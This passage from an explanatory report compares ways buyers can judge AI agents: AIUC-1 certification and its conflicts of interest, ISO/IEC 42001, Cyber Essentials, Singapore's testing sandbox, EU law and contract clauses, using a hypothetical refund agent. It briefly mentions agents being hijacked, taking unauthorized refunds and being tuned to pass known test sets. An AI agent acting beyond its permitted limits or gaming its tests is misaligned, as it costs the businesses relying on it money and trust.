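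Most of the other holders are also established technology companies. Lovable, whose product builds apps from a written description, became the first certified platform for coding agents in August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Lovable’s answer to enterprise AI risk is an insurance policy from Lloyd’s*). The coding tool Cursor added the certificate to its security page later that month and supplies the certificate and report on request (ConductAtlas, 2026, *Cursor Security Practices*). BlackLine, which sells accounting software, was certified in November (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). Recraft, which makes an image generator, also holds a certificate.

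No company with fewer than 50 staff appears to have announced a certificate. AIUC publishes no price. Mindgard, which sells security tests for AI, considers certification realistic mainly for large businesses, because a company has to pay for the audit, the quarterly tests and the engineering to fix whatever they find. Dattani himself said that certification does not make sense for many companies yet.

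If certification cost a hypothetical $60,000 a year, the careful vendor in the earlier example, which has five customers, would need ten to break even.

A small vendor might do better to build its agent on a platform that already meets much of the standard. Limebear writes that companies building on ElevenLabs' platform start with up to 75% of the requirements met and typically finish in four weeks. Immobiliare.it certified an agent that answers questions about properties this way, and its engineers spent less than two hours setting up the tests. ElevenLabs sells the platform, and Immobiliare.it is the largest property site in Italy, so a five-person company may find the process harder. Still, sharing the work across a platform's customers is the most plausible way to make certification affordable for small vendors.

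### What the certificate covers

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser points out that the standard does not define an AI agent, so vendors can choose both what qualifies and which product to submit. Vendors also have a say in which tools, data and uses the certificate covers. Zeltser warns that a certificate for "the agent", with no further details, probably does not cover what a given customer uses.

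By July 2026, AIUC had published scoping guidance that links the requirements to an agent's capabilities, design and setting, which makes it harder for a vendor to skip an inconvenient requirement. The vendor still chooses which product to certify, so it can leave out the refund agent, as it can in a SOC 2 audit.

The standard also bases several kinds of tests on the vendor's risk taxonomy, including the tool-call tests in D004. If the refund vendor lists "offensive replies" and "data leaks" but not "refunds outside the customer's policy", the retailer has no guarantee that refunds will be tested, though AIUC's staff may still test them because they design the scenarios themselves. The retailer can ask to see the taxonomy and ask the vendor to add late refunds before the next quarterly test.

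Even a well-chosen scope does not include the retailer's own settings. AIUC told the financial regulators that a provider's certificate does not by itself show that a customer has set up an agent properly. This warning is especially believable because AIUC sells certificates. Its filing gives the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorized refund. The evidence includes the limits on the refund tool, the records of what the agent did, and an independent test of unauthorized actions. The business using the agent then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

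A certificate can go out of date before it expires. AIUC's filing lists changes that should prompt a new assessment, including a different model, new instructions, extra tools and higher transaction limits. The standard requires the vendor to name someone to approve such changes and to record the approval. But if the vendor moves to a cheaper model the day after a quarterly test, AIUC might not test the new version for three months. If the retailer handles about 2,500 refund requests in that time and the new model gets 2% of them wrong, that makes 50 wrong refunds while the certificate is still valid. The weekly run of 200 saved emails described earlier would probably catch the problem much sooner.

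Mindgard found no public procedure for handling an agent that fails a quarterly test, and no stated deadline for fixing the fault. A buyer relying on the certificate could add its own rule to the contract, such as requiring the vendor to report any failed retest within five days.

Buyers can look up some certificates on the STAR Registry, a public list of cloud and AI providers' security measures. Companies on the registry have been able to add an AIUC-1 mark to their entries since June 2026, according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), the non-profit that runs it. A listing helps to show that a certificate is genuine. It adds less evidence about the agent, because the mark is based on AIUC's tests and the Alliance helped to develop the standard. A vendor that is not on the registry cannot display the mark there, so a missing entry is only weak evidence that the vendor has no certificate.

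### One company in several roles

Zeltser also objects that the vendor picks and pays its auditor, which creates the same incentive problem as with SOC 2 reports. Schellman says UiPath chose it partly because of their long-standing relationship. An auditor that knows a company's systems can work faster and may notice more, but it also has an established client to lose.

AIUC has its own conflict of interest. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the attack tests, issues the certificates and earns money from the insurance. Zack Korman, a security researcher whose argument Zeltser cites, sees a conflict at every step. D004 calls for records of the testers' independence, but AIUC does the testing and charges for the certificate, so it has a financial interest in the result even though it is independent of the vendor.

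Dattani said that AIUC combined these roles at first to learn quickly where the standard was unclear, and that it is now opening them to other firms. Other firms now do the audits, including BSI, a British certification company, and Sensiba (2026), which received full accreditation in November. AIUC kept the technical tests because, according to Dattani, it is hard to tell whether somebody else has run them properly. That difficulty is real, but anyone who wants to check AIUC's own work faces it too.

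Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Bond issuers paid agencies to rate their bonds, and an agency that gave low ratings risked losing business to a rival. Agencies gave high ratings to many bonds that later failed, and the investors who relied on them bore most of the losses. A furniture retailer that relies on a vendor's certificate is in a similar position.

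AIUC's founders reply that they lose money if certified agents cause losses, so they have a strong incentive to keep the standard high. The strength of this reply depends on how AIUC is paid. Dattani said that AIUC receives one fee for certification and another from insurers. Why You Should Join and Mindgard report that an insurance company collects the premiums and pays the claims, while AIUC receives a commission on each policy. AIUC may also receive a contingent commission, which is a bonus for keeping total claims below a target.

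Some invented figures show how much this might matter. Suppose AIUC has arranged 100 policies at $20,000 each, for $2 million in total premiums. It gets a 15% commission, plus a $100,000 bonus if claims for the year stay below $1.2 million. Certifying a careless vendor would bring AIUC a $30,000 fee and $3,000 in commission. If the vendor's agent later causes a $500,000 claim, the insurer pays it, and AIUC loses its bonus only if the claim takes the total past $1.2 million. If the chance of losing the bonus this way is 10%, AIUC's expected loss is $10,000, compared with the $33,000 it gains. If claims have already passed $1.2 million that year, AIUC has already lost the bonus, and another claim doesn't change that.

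The best version of AIUC's reply is that it has more to lose in the long run, because an insurer with heavy losses could end the partnership. This gives AIUC a stronger reason for care than a certifier with no link to insurance would have. But the rating agencies also had reputations and future business to protect, and they still gave inflated ratings. The reply also doesn't apply to certified vendors that buy no insurance, since AIUC would lose no commission when their agents failed. Stan writes that customers who use a certified agent are insured, but Mindgard describes the insurance as a separate purchase that certified companies can decline.

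Having a single tester creates another risk, even if AIUC is honest. AIUC warns in its filing that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence". If its scenarios missed one kind of hijacking email, every certified agent could be vulnerable to the same attack, and buyers couldn't detect this by comparing certificates.

### A standard with outside accreditors

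ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, has a different structure. Certification covers a company's management system for AI, meaning its policies, responsibilities and routines for assessing risks and correcting problems. Certification firms carry out the audits, and national accreditation bodies check the firms. BSI, for example, is accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 by bodies in the US, the Netherlands and the UK. Sensiba dates the first US accreditation to September 2024.

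ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets rules for the firms that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, including what their auditors must know about AI. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certifiers of management systems, which forbid them to offer consulting on those systems. A certifier that helped its clients close gaps, as AIUC does, would have trouble meeting that rule. Vendors still choose and pay their certifier, but an accreditation body that earns nothing from an individual certificate can suspend a certifier that does poor work. AIUC-1 has no such outside body, because AIUC accredits the auditors itself.

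ISO/IEC 42001 is weaker on testing the agent, which matters most to the retailer. A certifier can confirm that the refund vendor assesses its risks every year, assigns someone to each and reviews complaints, without anybody trying to trick the agent. The certificate runs for three years with annual checks, whereas AIUC tests an agent every quarter. Zeltser suggests that buyers look for both certificates, since AIUC-1 covers the agent and ISO/IEC 42001 covers the organization around it. That is reasonable advice for a bank buying from UiPath, but a five-person vendor probably cannot afford both. A test on the retailer's own emails would give the retailer more useful evidence than a second certificate.

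AIUC could keep its tests and still let an outsider check them. Its October partnership with the American Institute of CPAs, which Bramwell reported, may be a step toward this. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as combining the SOC 2 and AIUC-1 assessments. The partnership would help buyers most if accountants could also examine a sample of AIUC's test logs and grading.

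### How to tell whether it works

Nobody appears to have published evidence that certified agents cause less harm than similar uncertified ones. The most direct evidence would be a comparison of their incident rates. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of agents in each group that have an incident in a year, the number of agents needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

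for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of significance. If 10% of uncertified agents and 5% of certified ones had an incident, a researcher would need about 430 of each, far more than the handful of companies known to hold a certificate.

The two groups would also have to be comparable. An agent that handles a million emails has more chances to fail than one that handles a thousand, so researchers should count incidents per action. Certified vendors must keep logs, which may lead them to find and report incidents that other vendors never notice. A fair comparison needs common rules for what to report, and AIUC's filing proposes some. It defines an incident as an event in which AI causes or materially contributes to harm, such as a financial loss or an unauthorized action. A near miss is an event that could reasonably have become an incident but didn't, for instance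 because a control worked.

If certified agents turned out to be safer, that might be because careful vendors are more likely to apply. The certificate would still be useful to the retailer if only careful vendors obtained it, as in Spence's model. But a regulator deciding whether to make certification compulsory would need to know whether the process itself improves agents.

In a faster test, an outside group would attack certified and uncertified agents with scenarios that neither AIUC nor the vendors had seen. About 2,300 attempts on each side are enough to tell a 1% attack success rate from a 2% one. Since agents differ, the group should test several of each kind, say ten certified and ten uncertified support agents, with 2,300 attempts on each. At the earlier estimate of 23 cents a case, the model fees would be about $10,600. Writing good attacks would cost more. The vendors would also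 have to agree to take part, which AIUC could make a condition of certification.

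## Cyber Essentials and other government schemes for small firms

Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme for basic computer security, suits much smaller companies than AIUC-1, which involves paying for attack tests every quarter. Cyber Essentials starts at £320 a year, and organisations with fewer than 50 staff hold more than two-thirds of its certificates. It doesn't cover AI agents, but it has run since 2014, long enough to give some idea of whether a short, cheap checklist helps small firms and their customers.

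The scheme is meant to stop common attacks by people using widely available tools, not skilled attackers who have picked a target. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which the UK's technology ministry commissioned from the research firm Pye Tait, lists its five controls:

- Firewalls let in only the connections that the company needs.
- Secure configuration means setting up computers and other devices to run only the services they need.
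- User access control gives accounts only to authorised people, and limits each account to what its user needs.
- Malware protection blocks known malicious programs and untrusted software.
- Security updates fix known flaws once a fix is available.

At the basic level of Cyber Essentials, a company answers an online questionnaire, supplies supporting documents and has its board approve the answers. An assessor from one of more than 340 licensed firms reviews the answers but doesn't test the company's computers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the company's systems. Certificates at both levels last a year.

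The basic fees below date from May 2025 and come from URM Consulting's *How much does it cost for a basic Level Cyber Essentials assessment?* Certifiers set their own prices for Cyber Essentials Plus, and the table shows what Forensic Control (2026) charged in July, before tax.

| Staff | Basic | Plus, from one certifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | £320 | £1,350 |
| 10–49 | £440 | £1,600 |
| 50–249 | £500 | On request |
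| 250 or more | £600 | On request |

Forensic Control sells the smallest firms both levels of Cyber Essentials together for £1,800, or £360 per customer for a vendor with five customers. A SOC 2 audit would cost the same vendor roughly $2,000 to $6,000 per customer.

The fee is too low to separate careful vendors from careless ones. In the earlier example, a careless vendor gained $14,000 a year per customer by passing for a careful one, so a £320 fee would not deter it. The work of meeting the controls might deter it, as might having to get its board to approve false answers. One organisation told the evaluators that a self-assessment gave it no confidence that suppliers did what they claimed, and a buyer with the same worry should ask for Cyber Essentials Plus.

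UK-based organisations with a turnover under £20 million can also get £25,000 of cyber insurance at no extra cost if they certify the whole organisation. The insurance includes a 24-hour helpline for incidents. Some users told the evaluators that £25,000 would not cover a serious attack.

Since 2014 the UK's central government has required the certificate for some contracts, mainly those that involve personal information or certain IT services. In the evaluation's survey of 606 current and former certificate holders, 35% gave this as their main reason for first getting certified. Few small firms get certified without such a rule. In 2023, about 31% of British companies with 250 or more staff held a certificate, compared with 3.8% of those with 10 to 49 staff and 0.2% of those with fewer than ten.

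Buyers can look up a certificate on a public register, according to SureCloud. Certification shortens buyers' own security checks but does not replace them. Survey respondents estimated that they spent 264 minutes checking a supplier with no certificate, 206 minutes if it had the basic certificate, and 180 minutes if it had Plus. Some suppliers said that certification had not shortened the questionnaires they received.

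Organisations with ISO 27001, a broader standard, don't always meet all five Cyber Essentials controls. In the evaluators' survey of 53 organisations that had ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the five.

### Fewer insurance claims

The most striking evidence for the scheme comes from insurance claims. DSIT cites 2022 data in which certified organisations made 80% fewer cyber claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. The NCSC, the UK government's cybersecurity agency, later put the difference at 92%, using data from the company that provides the free insurance. The minister for cybersecurity said in a speech that "we can now prove" the scheme's benefits.

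Careful firms are more likely to apply for the certificate, so the lower claim rate among certified firms doesn't prove that the certificate prevents claims. Suppose it has no effect, and that careful firms have a 1% chance of making a claim in a year and careless firms 10%. If nine in ten certified firms are careful but only one in ten uncertified firms is, 1.9% of certified firms will claim, compared with 9.1% of the others. Certified firms would then be 79% less likely to claim.

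For carefulness alone to explain the 92% difference, careless firms would have to claim 12.5 times as often as careful ones, even if every certified firm were careful and every uncertified one careless. That is a large gap, but it is possible if careful firms already use firewalls and install updates. In that case, the controls would work well but the certificate would add little. Certified organisations told the evaluators that they would probably have adopted the controls anyway.

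Two studies by Such and colleagues, which DSIT summarises, provide better evidence for the controls themselves. In 2015 they examined 200 flaws that attackers could exploit over the internet and found that the controls dealt with 99% of them. In 2019 they looked at 20 small and medium-sized firms and found that the controls fully dealt with 69% of 137 flaws and partly with another 29%. Both studies counted flaws, not successful attacks, so they cannot show how many break-ins the controls prevent.

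The evaluation's own surveys add little on this point. Certification firms passed the questionnaire on to their clients, so the sample was not random, and the evaluators could not match certified organisations with similar uncertified ones. Only 8% of users had noticed fewer incidents since they began using the scheme to manage risks from suppliers, while 57% found it too hard to judge.

As with AIUC-1, the certificate can still help buyers identify careful suppliers. It becomes less useful for this once a government makes it compulsory, because careless firms also apply. Its value then depends on whether assessors get those firms to adopt the controls.

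### A short list for agents

If the refund agent's vendor held a Cyber Essentials certificate, the retailer would have some assurance about the vendor's own computers. The malware control, for example, addresses the kind of infection that preceded the Context.ai breach. The certificate would not show whether the agent follows the refund policy.

A government could write a similar list for agents. The one below is a proposal, with questions for a basic self-assessment and tests for a hands-on version:

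| Control | Question for the vendor | Test by an assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Does the agent use its own account, with only the permissions on a written list? | Try an action that is not on the list |
| Limits | Does a system that the vendor cannot change cap what the agent can spend? | Try a $501 refund, then five $500 refunds in one day |
| Stopping | Can the customer stop the agent and cancel its keys without the vendor's help? | Stop the agent halfway through a batch of dummy emails |
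| Records | Can the customer see every action the agent took? | Pick ten refunds from the payment account and find each one in the agent's log |
| Changes | Does the vendor rerun saved tests before it changes the model, instructions or tools? | Ask for the test results from the last two changes |

An assessor could probably do all this in a day, so it might cost about as much as Cyber Essentials Plus. Some well-known products, such as HubSpot's background agents, might fail the stopping test.

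An agent could pass every test in the table and still refund a wardrobe on day 31. An agent's behaviour is much harder to assess with a checklist than a firewall setting. Any competent assessor will get the same answer about whether a firewall blocks a connection. An agent's reliability is a rate, and confirming a low failure rate could take an assessor 100 hours or more, which a fee of a few hundred pounds cannot cover.

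The right answer also varies from one customer to the next. A furniture shop and a dentist can use the same firewall rule, but one shop accepts returns for 30 days and another for 60. If the government published a single set of test emails, vendors would tune their agents to pass it.

Finally, the security-update control works because an assessor only has to check that a firm has installed the fixes software companies publish, but no published fix stops all hijacking of AI agents.

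A scheme could avoid some of these problems by requiring vendors to disclose a failure rate, with no pass mark. Each vendor would state the number of cases, the number of failures, the version tested and who chose the cases, and an assessor would regrade 50 cases picked at random. That sample would be too small to confirm a low failure rate, but it would expose a vendor that had invented its results or graded them generously. The retailer could then decide what rate to accept.

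### Singapore's paired tests

In February 2025 Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit arm of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched a pilot that paired 17 organisations using AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. Each application had to be in use or intended for use. The tester had to be independent of the organisations that built and used the application, and had to test all of it, not just the model inside it.

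The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that only five of the 17 applications served people outside the organisation, and 12 involved a person in their work. Some included agents, but others summarised documents, translated text or answered questions, so the pilot provides fairly little evidence about agents that act alone. The organisations cared most about accuracy and robustness, compliance with rules for their particular use, and harmful content.

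Deciding what to test was hard. Nobody had suitable test data ready, and the testers rarely used public test sets except to check for harmful content. They mostly built test cases for each application, and many added deliberate attacks or simulations of unusual situations. People could not grade everything, so testers often used a language model as a judge and had to check its grades against those of human experts.

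The foundation also concluded that testers need to examine the steps an agent takes as well as the result. For example, a refund agent might pay the right amount after looking up the wrong customer's order, and a test that checks only the final payment would miss the error.

In July 2025 the pilot became a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which AI Verify Foundation now also offers to makers of agents. OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) describes tests that last up to three months and end in a published case study. Participants don't receive regulatory approval by taking part.

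The AI Verify Foundation charges nothing for introductions or guidance, but testers may charge for their work. The foundation was working on a plan to pay part of these fees for the companies that build or use the applications. Some testers worked for free, and the foundation warns in its guidance that they may hope to win paid business later. A tester with that hope has a reason to please the company it is testing, much as an auditor does.

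The sandbox couldn't certify small vendors in large numbers. The organisers must learn something new from each application, so a second refund agent might not qualify. The pilot covered 17 applications in about three months, whereas Cyber Essentials was issuing more than 3,500 certificates a month by early 2024. The foundation has since announced an accreditation programme for outside testers, based on lessons from the sandbox. This could help more vendors, because a retailer that cannot judge a test could at least check whether the tester was accredited.

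IMDA also published a governance framework for agents in January 2026. Under its four parts, organisations should limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, have people approve important steps, test the agent and restrict its access to systems throughout its life, and help users act responsibly (summarised in Crowdfund Insider, *Singapore Launches Governance Framework for Agentic AI at Davos*, 2026).

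Singapore's framework is voluntary and applies both to companies that build agents and to those that buy them, according to Bird & Bird's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The company using an agent remains legally accountable for the agent's actions, whether it built or bought it. A furniture retailer in Singapore could use the framework as a list of questions for its vendor. If the vendor replies only that it "follows the framework", the retailer still has no evidence that this is true.

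### What the EU asks of a high-risk agent

The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. A refund agent for a furniture shop would probably not be high-risk, but if the same five-person vendor also sold an agent that screens job applications, the act would treat that use as high-risk.

The vendor could assess that agent itself. The European Commission's *Article 43* assigns most of the listed high-risk uses, including hiring, to a procedure called internal control, which is done without an outside assessor. The main exception is biometric systems, such as facial recognition, which sometimes require an outside assessor.

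Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out the steps. The vendor confirms that its quality management system meets the act's requirements. It then uses its technical documentation to judge whether the agent meets the rules on matters such as risk management, human oversight and accuracy. It also checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring the agent after sale match the documentation. If all three checks pass, the vendor signs a declaration of conformity.

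The vendor's declaration involves less outside checking than the basic level of Cyber Essentials, where an assessor reads the answers. The retailer should therefore treat it as the vendor's own claim, though one with legal consequences if it is false. The act also requires the vendor to state the agent's accuracy in its instructions for use, which gives the retailer a specific figure to ask about.

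The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the EU AI Act in July and reduced paperwork for small companies. The European Commission must produce a simplified technical documentation form that small and medium-sized companies may use. Their quality management systems can also be simpler, but must still provide the level of protection the act requires.

Another provision could help a small vendor get information from its model provider. Until now, a five-person company has had little power to demand anything from a supplier the size of OpenAI or Google. The provision requires the vendor and provider to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the vendor needs to comply, and the amendments add fines for companies that break this rule.

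The amendments also postponed the high-risk rules. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley.

A system already on the market when the rules start to apply is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, so the vendor could launch its hiring agent in November 2027 and stay outside the rules for some time. Vendors and regulators may well disagree about whether switching to a new model counts as a significant change.

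Fines alone are unlikely to deter a careless small vendor. For small companies, the act caps the fine for breaking most of the high-risk rules at €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. A vendor whose annual turnover is $100,000, from five customers paying $20,000 each, would pay at most $3,000. It has more to fear from the authorities' power to order a product off the market.

### The US initiative

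The United States has no equivalent certificate for agents. In February 2026 its standards agency, NIST, launched an initiative led by CAISI. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes plans to support industry standards, encourage open protocols for agents and fund research, including security evaluations intended partly to help with "consumer comparison".

The initiative launched without a test method, pass mark or certificate, though Pillsbury (2026) expected testing and assurance to become one of its areas of focus. NIST began by asking companies how they secure agents, including how they test them before use and monitor them afterwards. It also invited banks, health-care providers and schools to discuss what stops them from adopting AI. For now, a small vendor can learn more about testing from CAISI's other work, such as its hijacking competition and its advice on searching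 test logs for cheating.

Voluntary standards would not remove the need for testing either. Gunter Ollmann, an executive at the security-testing company Cobalt Labs, told SiliconANGLE that standards alone will not prevent abuse and that companies need to keep testing how agents behave under attack. His company sells such tests, but the hijacking results support his claim. If NIST publishes comparisons, they will probably cover the best-known models and agents first. That would help the refund vendor choose a model, but the retailer would still need a test of the refund agent.

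## The EU Product Liability Directive and the sales contract: who pays when an agent does harm

A vendor that has to pay for its agent's failures has a reason to prevent them. A voluntary promise to pay is also evidence about the agent, because the promise costs a vendor more if its agent fails often.

Suppose the refund vendor promises to repay every refund that breaks the retailer's policy. The retailer gets 10,000 requests a year, and each wrong refund costs it $100 on average. A careful vendor whose agent gets 0.07% of requests wrong would repay about $700 a year, and a careless vendor whose agent gets 2% wrong would repay $20,000. The promise would distinguish the two vendors, as the badge in the earlier example was meant to, because it would cost the careful one less than $6,000 per customer and the careless one more than $14,000.

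The promise works only if the retailer notices the wrong refunds. If the retailer caught three in ten, the careless vendor would repay $6,000 a year and still profit from making the promise. The weekly comparison of refunds with returned goods therefore also makes the promise more informative.

A duty that the law imposes also gives every vendor a reason to take care, but like a compulsory certificate, it doesn't help buyers tell which vendors are careful.

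### What the EU directive requires

From 9 December 2026, European Union law will make software companies pay for some of the harm their products do, even if they were careful. *Liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. It counts software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and the company that develops it as the manufacturer.

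Suppose a five-person vendor sells households an agent that tidies computer files, and the agent deletes the only copy of a family's photographs. To win compensation, the family must prove that the agent was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. They don't have to prove that the vendor was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. An agent that is merely slow or unhelpful is not defective in this sense.

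The family could hardly prove a defect without seeing how the agent works, so the directive lets the court order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results, once they have shown that their claim is plausible. The court can also make the vendor compile the evidence in an understandable form, and it can protect trade secrets during the case.

The court must also presume that the agent was defective in some circumstances:

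- The vendor fails to disclose the evidence.
- The agent breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- The agent obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- The case is so complex that proving a defect would be excessively difficult, and the family shows that a defect is likely.

The last of these matters most for AI. The family doesn't have to explain how the agent works internally or why that makes the case hard to prove. A court can similarly presume that the defect caused the damage. The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions, and records of exactly which version ran and how it performed in tests would help.

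Under the directive, a vendor whose defective agent injures someone owes that person full compensation even if a stranger hijacked the agent. A vendor that can still update its product remains liable for defects its updates introduce and for harm caused by missing security updates. Vendors are also liable for defective components they build in, including free software written by volunteers, who are exempt. If the fault lies in a rented language model, the injured person could probably sue both the vendor and the model provider and recover the full amount from either.

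A vendor can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, so its own ignorance is not a defence. This argument would probably fail for hijacking, which researchers have documented for years.

### Whose losses the directive covers

The directive compensates only natural persons, meaning human beings as opposed to companies, and only for certain kinds of damage. The furniture retailer would get almost nothing from it:

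| What an agent does | Does the directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| Pays $150,000 in false refunds from the retailer's account | No. The retailer is a company and has lost only money |
| Deletes the retailer's order records | No. The data served a professional purpose |
| Fails to send a customer a refund she is owed | No. She has lost only money |
| Sends a customer's address to a stranger | No, though data protection law may apply |
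| Rejects job applicants because of their age | No, though discrimination law may apply |
| Deletes a family's private photographs for good | Yes |
| Causes a physical injury through a defect | Yes |

Some cases will be harder to classify. If a customer asks whether a wardrobe needs a wall bracket and the agent wrongly says no, the wardrobe could fall on somebody. The directive covers software but not mere information, such as the content of an e-book. Courts may have to decide whether the agent's bad advice is more like software or more like information.

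The exclusion of lost money matters especially for agents that make payments. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the new rules with JPMorgan Chase's October warning that customers who give an agent their bank login will bear any resulting losses. Under the directive, those customers couldn't recover the money from the agent's vendor either.

Januschewsky (2026) argues in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the directive matters more to small software firms than the EU's AI Act does. He runs a one-person business in Austria and is about to release his first app to outside testers. His argument is convincing for apps that people use at home. But for an agent that works only inside other companies' systems, most of the likely losses are commercial, and the directive leaves those to contracts and other laws.

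One article gives small software makers some relief. If a larger company builds a small vendor's software into its own product, the larger company can agree in the contract not to recover from the vendor any compensation it pays for harm the software causes. The vendor must have been a micro or small enterprise when it put the software on the market, which means fewer than 50 staff and a limited turnover or balance sheet, counting any linked companies. Injured people can still sue the vendor directly. The article doesn't help a vendor that sells a finished agent under its own name, as the refund vendor does.

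### Where it is law

A directive takes effect through national laws, and many governments are late in passing theirs. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no visible progress. According to Januschewsky, Germany has since finished too, with parliament passing the law on 8 October and the government publishing it on 27 October. On 4 December, five days before the deadline, Austria still had no government bill before parliament.

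In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't sue a private company under the directive itself and has to use the older national law, which often left it unclear whether software counted as a product. The national laws will also differ in places. Reed Smith reports that Finland will not accept the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany keeps it for most products. Finland and Sweden have also proposed less demanding wording for when a case counts as too difficult to prove, which would make the presumption easier for injured people to use.

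Sellers should also check the start date in older summaries. The directive originally applied to products placed on the market after 9 December, and a correction changed this to after 8 December.

### What the sales contract adds

The directive doesn't cover the retailer's losses, so the retailer depends mainly on its contract with the vendor, where three kinds of clause matter most. A warranty is a promise about the product, such as "the agent will issue no more than 0.3% of refunds outside your policy", and the retailer can claim damages if the promise is false. An indemnity is a promise to cover particular losses, often including other people's claims against the retailer. A cap limits the total the vendor has to pay.

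TermScout, a contract analysis company, reported in 2025 that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability, while only 38% capped their customers'. Those figures don't show how high the caps are, but a common cap is the amount the customer paid in the previous 12 months, which would be $20,000 for the refund agent. The table below assumes that the vendor has promised to cover each loss and can afford to pay. The cost of the data leak is invented.

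| Loss | Amount | Vendor pays | Retailer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 wrong refunds in a year, averaging $100 | $2,100 | $2,100 | $0 |
| A hijacker uses the whole $2,000 daily limit for a week | $14,000 | $14,000 | $0 |
| A thief steals the vendor's key and empties an account with no limits | $150,000 | $20,000 | $130,000 |
| The vendor leaks customers' records, and the retailer pays for lawyers, notices and claims | $200,000 | $20,000 | $180,000 |

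A cap of one year's fees is enough to cover ordinary mistakes and just enough to keep the promise useful as a signal. A careless vendor that had to repay $20,000 would lose more than the $14,000 it gains by passing for a careful one. With a $5,000 cap, it could make the same promise and still come out ahead. For thefts and leaks, the retailer needs either a higher cap or tighter limits in its own payment account, and the limits cost nothing to negotiate.

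Many contracts also contain a clause that only the written contract counts, which can make it hard to rely on anything the vendor said on its website. A buyer that chose an agent because of its published error rate should therefore have the rate written into the contract. Pieces Technologies did guarantee its 2023 rate by contract, but such a guarantee is useful only if the contract also defines an error and says who counts them. The refund vendor could offer something like this:

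> We will repay any refund that the agent issues outside the attached policy, within 30 days of receiving the payment record and the order record, up to $20,000 a year. We will also repay up to $100,000 a year if somebody steals your keys or customer data from our systems. We will not repay a refund that was wrong because your order records were wrong.

The two records settle most disputes, because they show the delivery date, the amount and the card. The last sentence protects the vendor from paying for the retailer's mistakes and gives the retailer a reason to keep its records accurate.

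Enforcing even a clear promise can cost more than it recovers. A retailer that is owed $14,000 might spend that much on a lawyer, especially if the vendor is in another country. The retailer can avoid this by paying the fee at the end of each quarter and keeping the right to deduct what the vendor owes. If the fee is $20,000 a year, the retailer would hold up to $5,000 in unpaid fees by the end of each quarter, enough to cover most ordinary errors.

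The vendor has a harder time recovering its losses from its model provider. If the provider changes the model and wrong refunds rise, the vendor owes the retailer the money, but it has probably accepted the provider's standard terms, which are likely to disclaim accuracy. A small vendor that offers a real warranty therefore has a strong reason to rerun its saved tests every week.

### When the vendor cannot pay

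A promise to pay for a loss is worth no more than the assets of whoever made it. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) showed that limited assets also weaken a company's incentive to take care, because the company ignores the part of a potential loss that it couldn't pay.

Suppose a small vendor sells an agent that pays invoices for large companies. Each year there is a 1% chance that the agent causes a $20 million loss, and a $60,000 safeguard would cut that chance to 0.2%. The expected loss would drop from $200,000 a year to $40,000, a saving of $160,000, so the safeguard is worth buying. But a vendor with only $500,000 in assets can lose at most $500,000. Its own expected loss would drop from $5,000 to $1,000, so the safeguard would save it $4,000, and a vendor that cares only about money won't buy it.

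If the vendor must pay whether or not it was careful, it needs $7.5 million in assets before the safeguard pays for itself, since 0.8% of $7.5 million is $60,000. Under a negligence rule, a vendor that installs the safeguard owes nothing if the loss happens anyway, so the safeguard saves it the full 1% and it needs only $6 million. Shavell found more generally that negligence gives companies with limited assets a somewhat better incentive to take care. The difference doesn't help here, because the vendor's $500,000 is far below either figure.

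Raising the cap in the contract doesn't help either once the cap exceeds what the vendor owns. If the refund vendor promises each of its five customers $100,000 for stolen keys, one break-in could hit all five and cost the vendor $500,000, which is everything it owns. The retailer should therefore ask the vendor how many other customers it has made the same promise to.

The problem is smaller if buyers limit the possible loss. With the $2,000 daily limit and the weekly check, a hijacker can take at most $70,000 from all five retailers. A vendor with $500,000 can pay that, so it would bear the whole loss and has the full incentive to prevent it. A limit in the buyer's payment account therefore makes the vendor's promise more credible too. For agents that need more freedom, someone else, usually an insurer, has to back the promise.

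The EU Product Liability Directive recognises that some manufacturers will be insolvent by the time an injured person wins a case. It lets countries set up schemes to compensate people in this position, preferably without public money, but doesn't require them to. It doesn't require vendors to carry insurance either.

### Vendor liability in the United States

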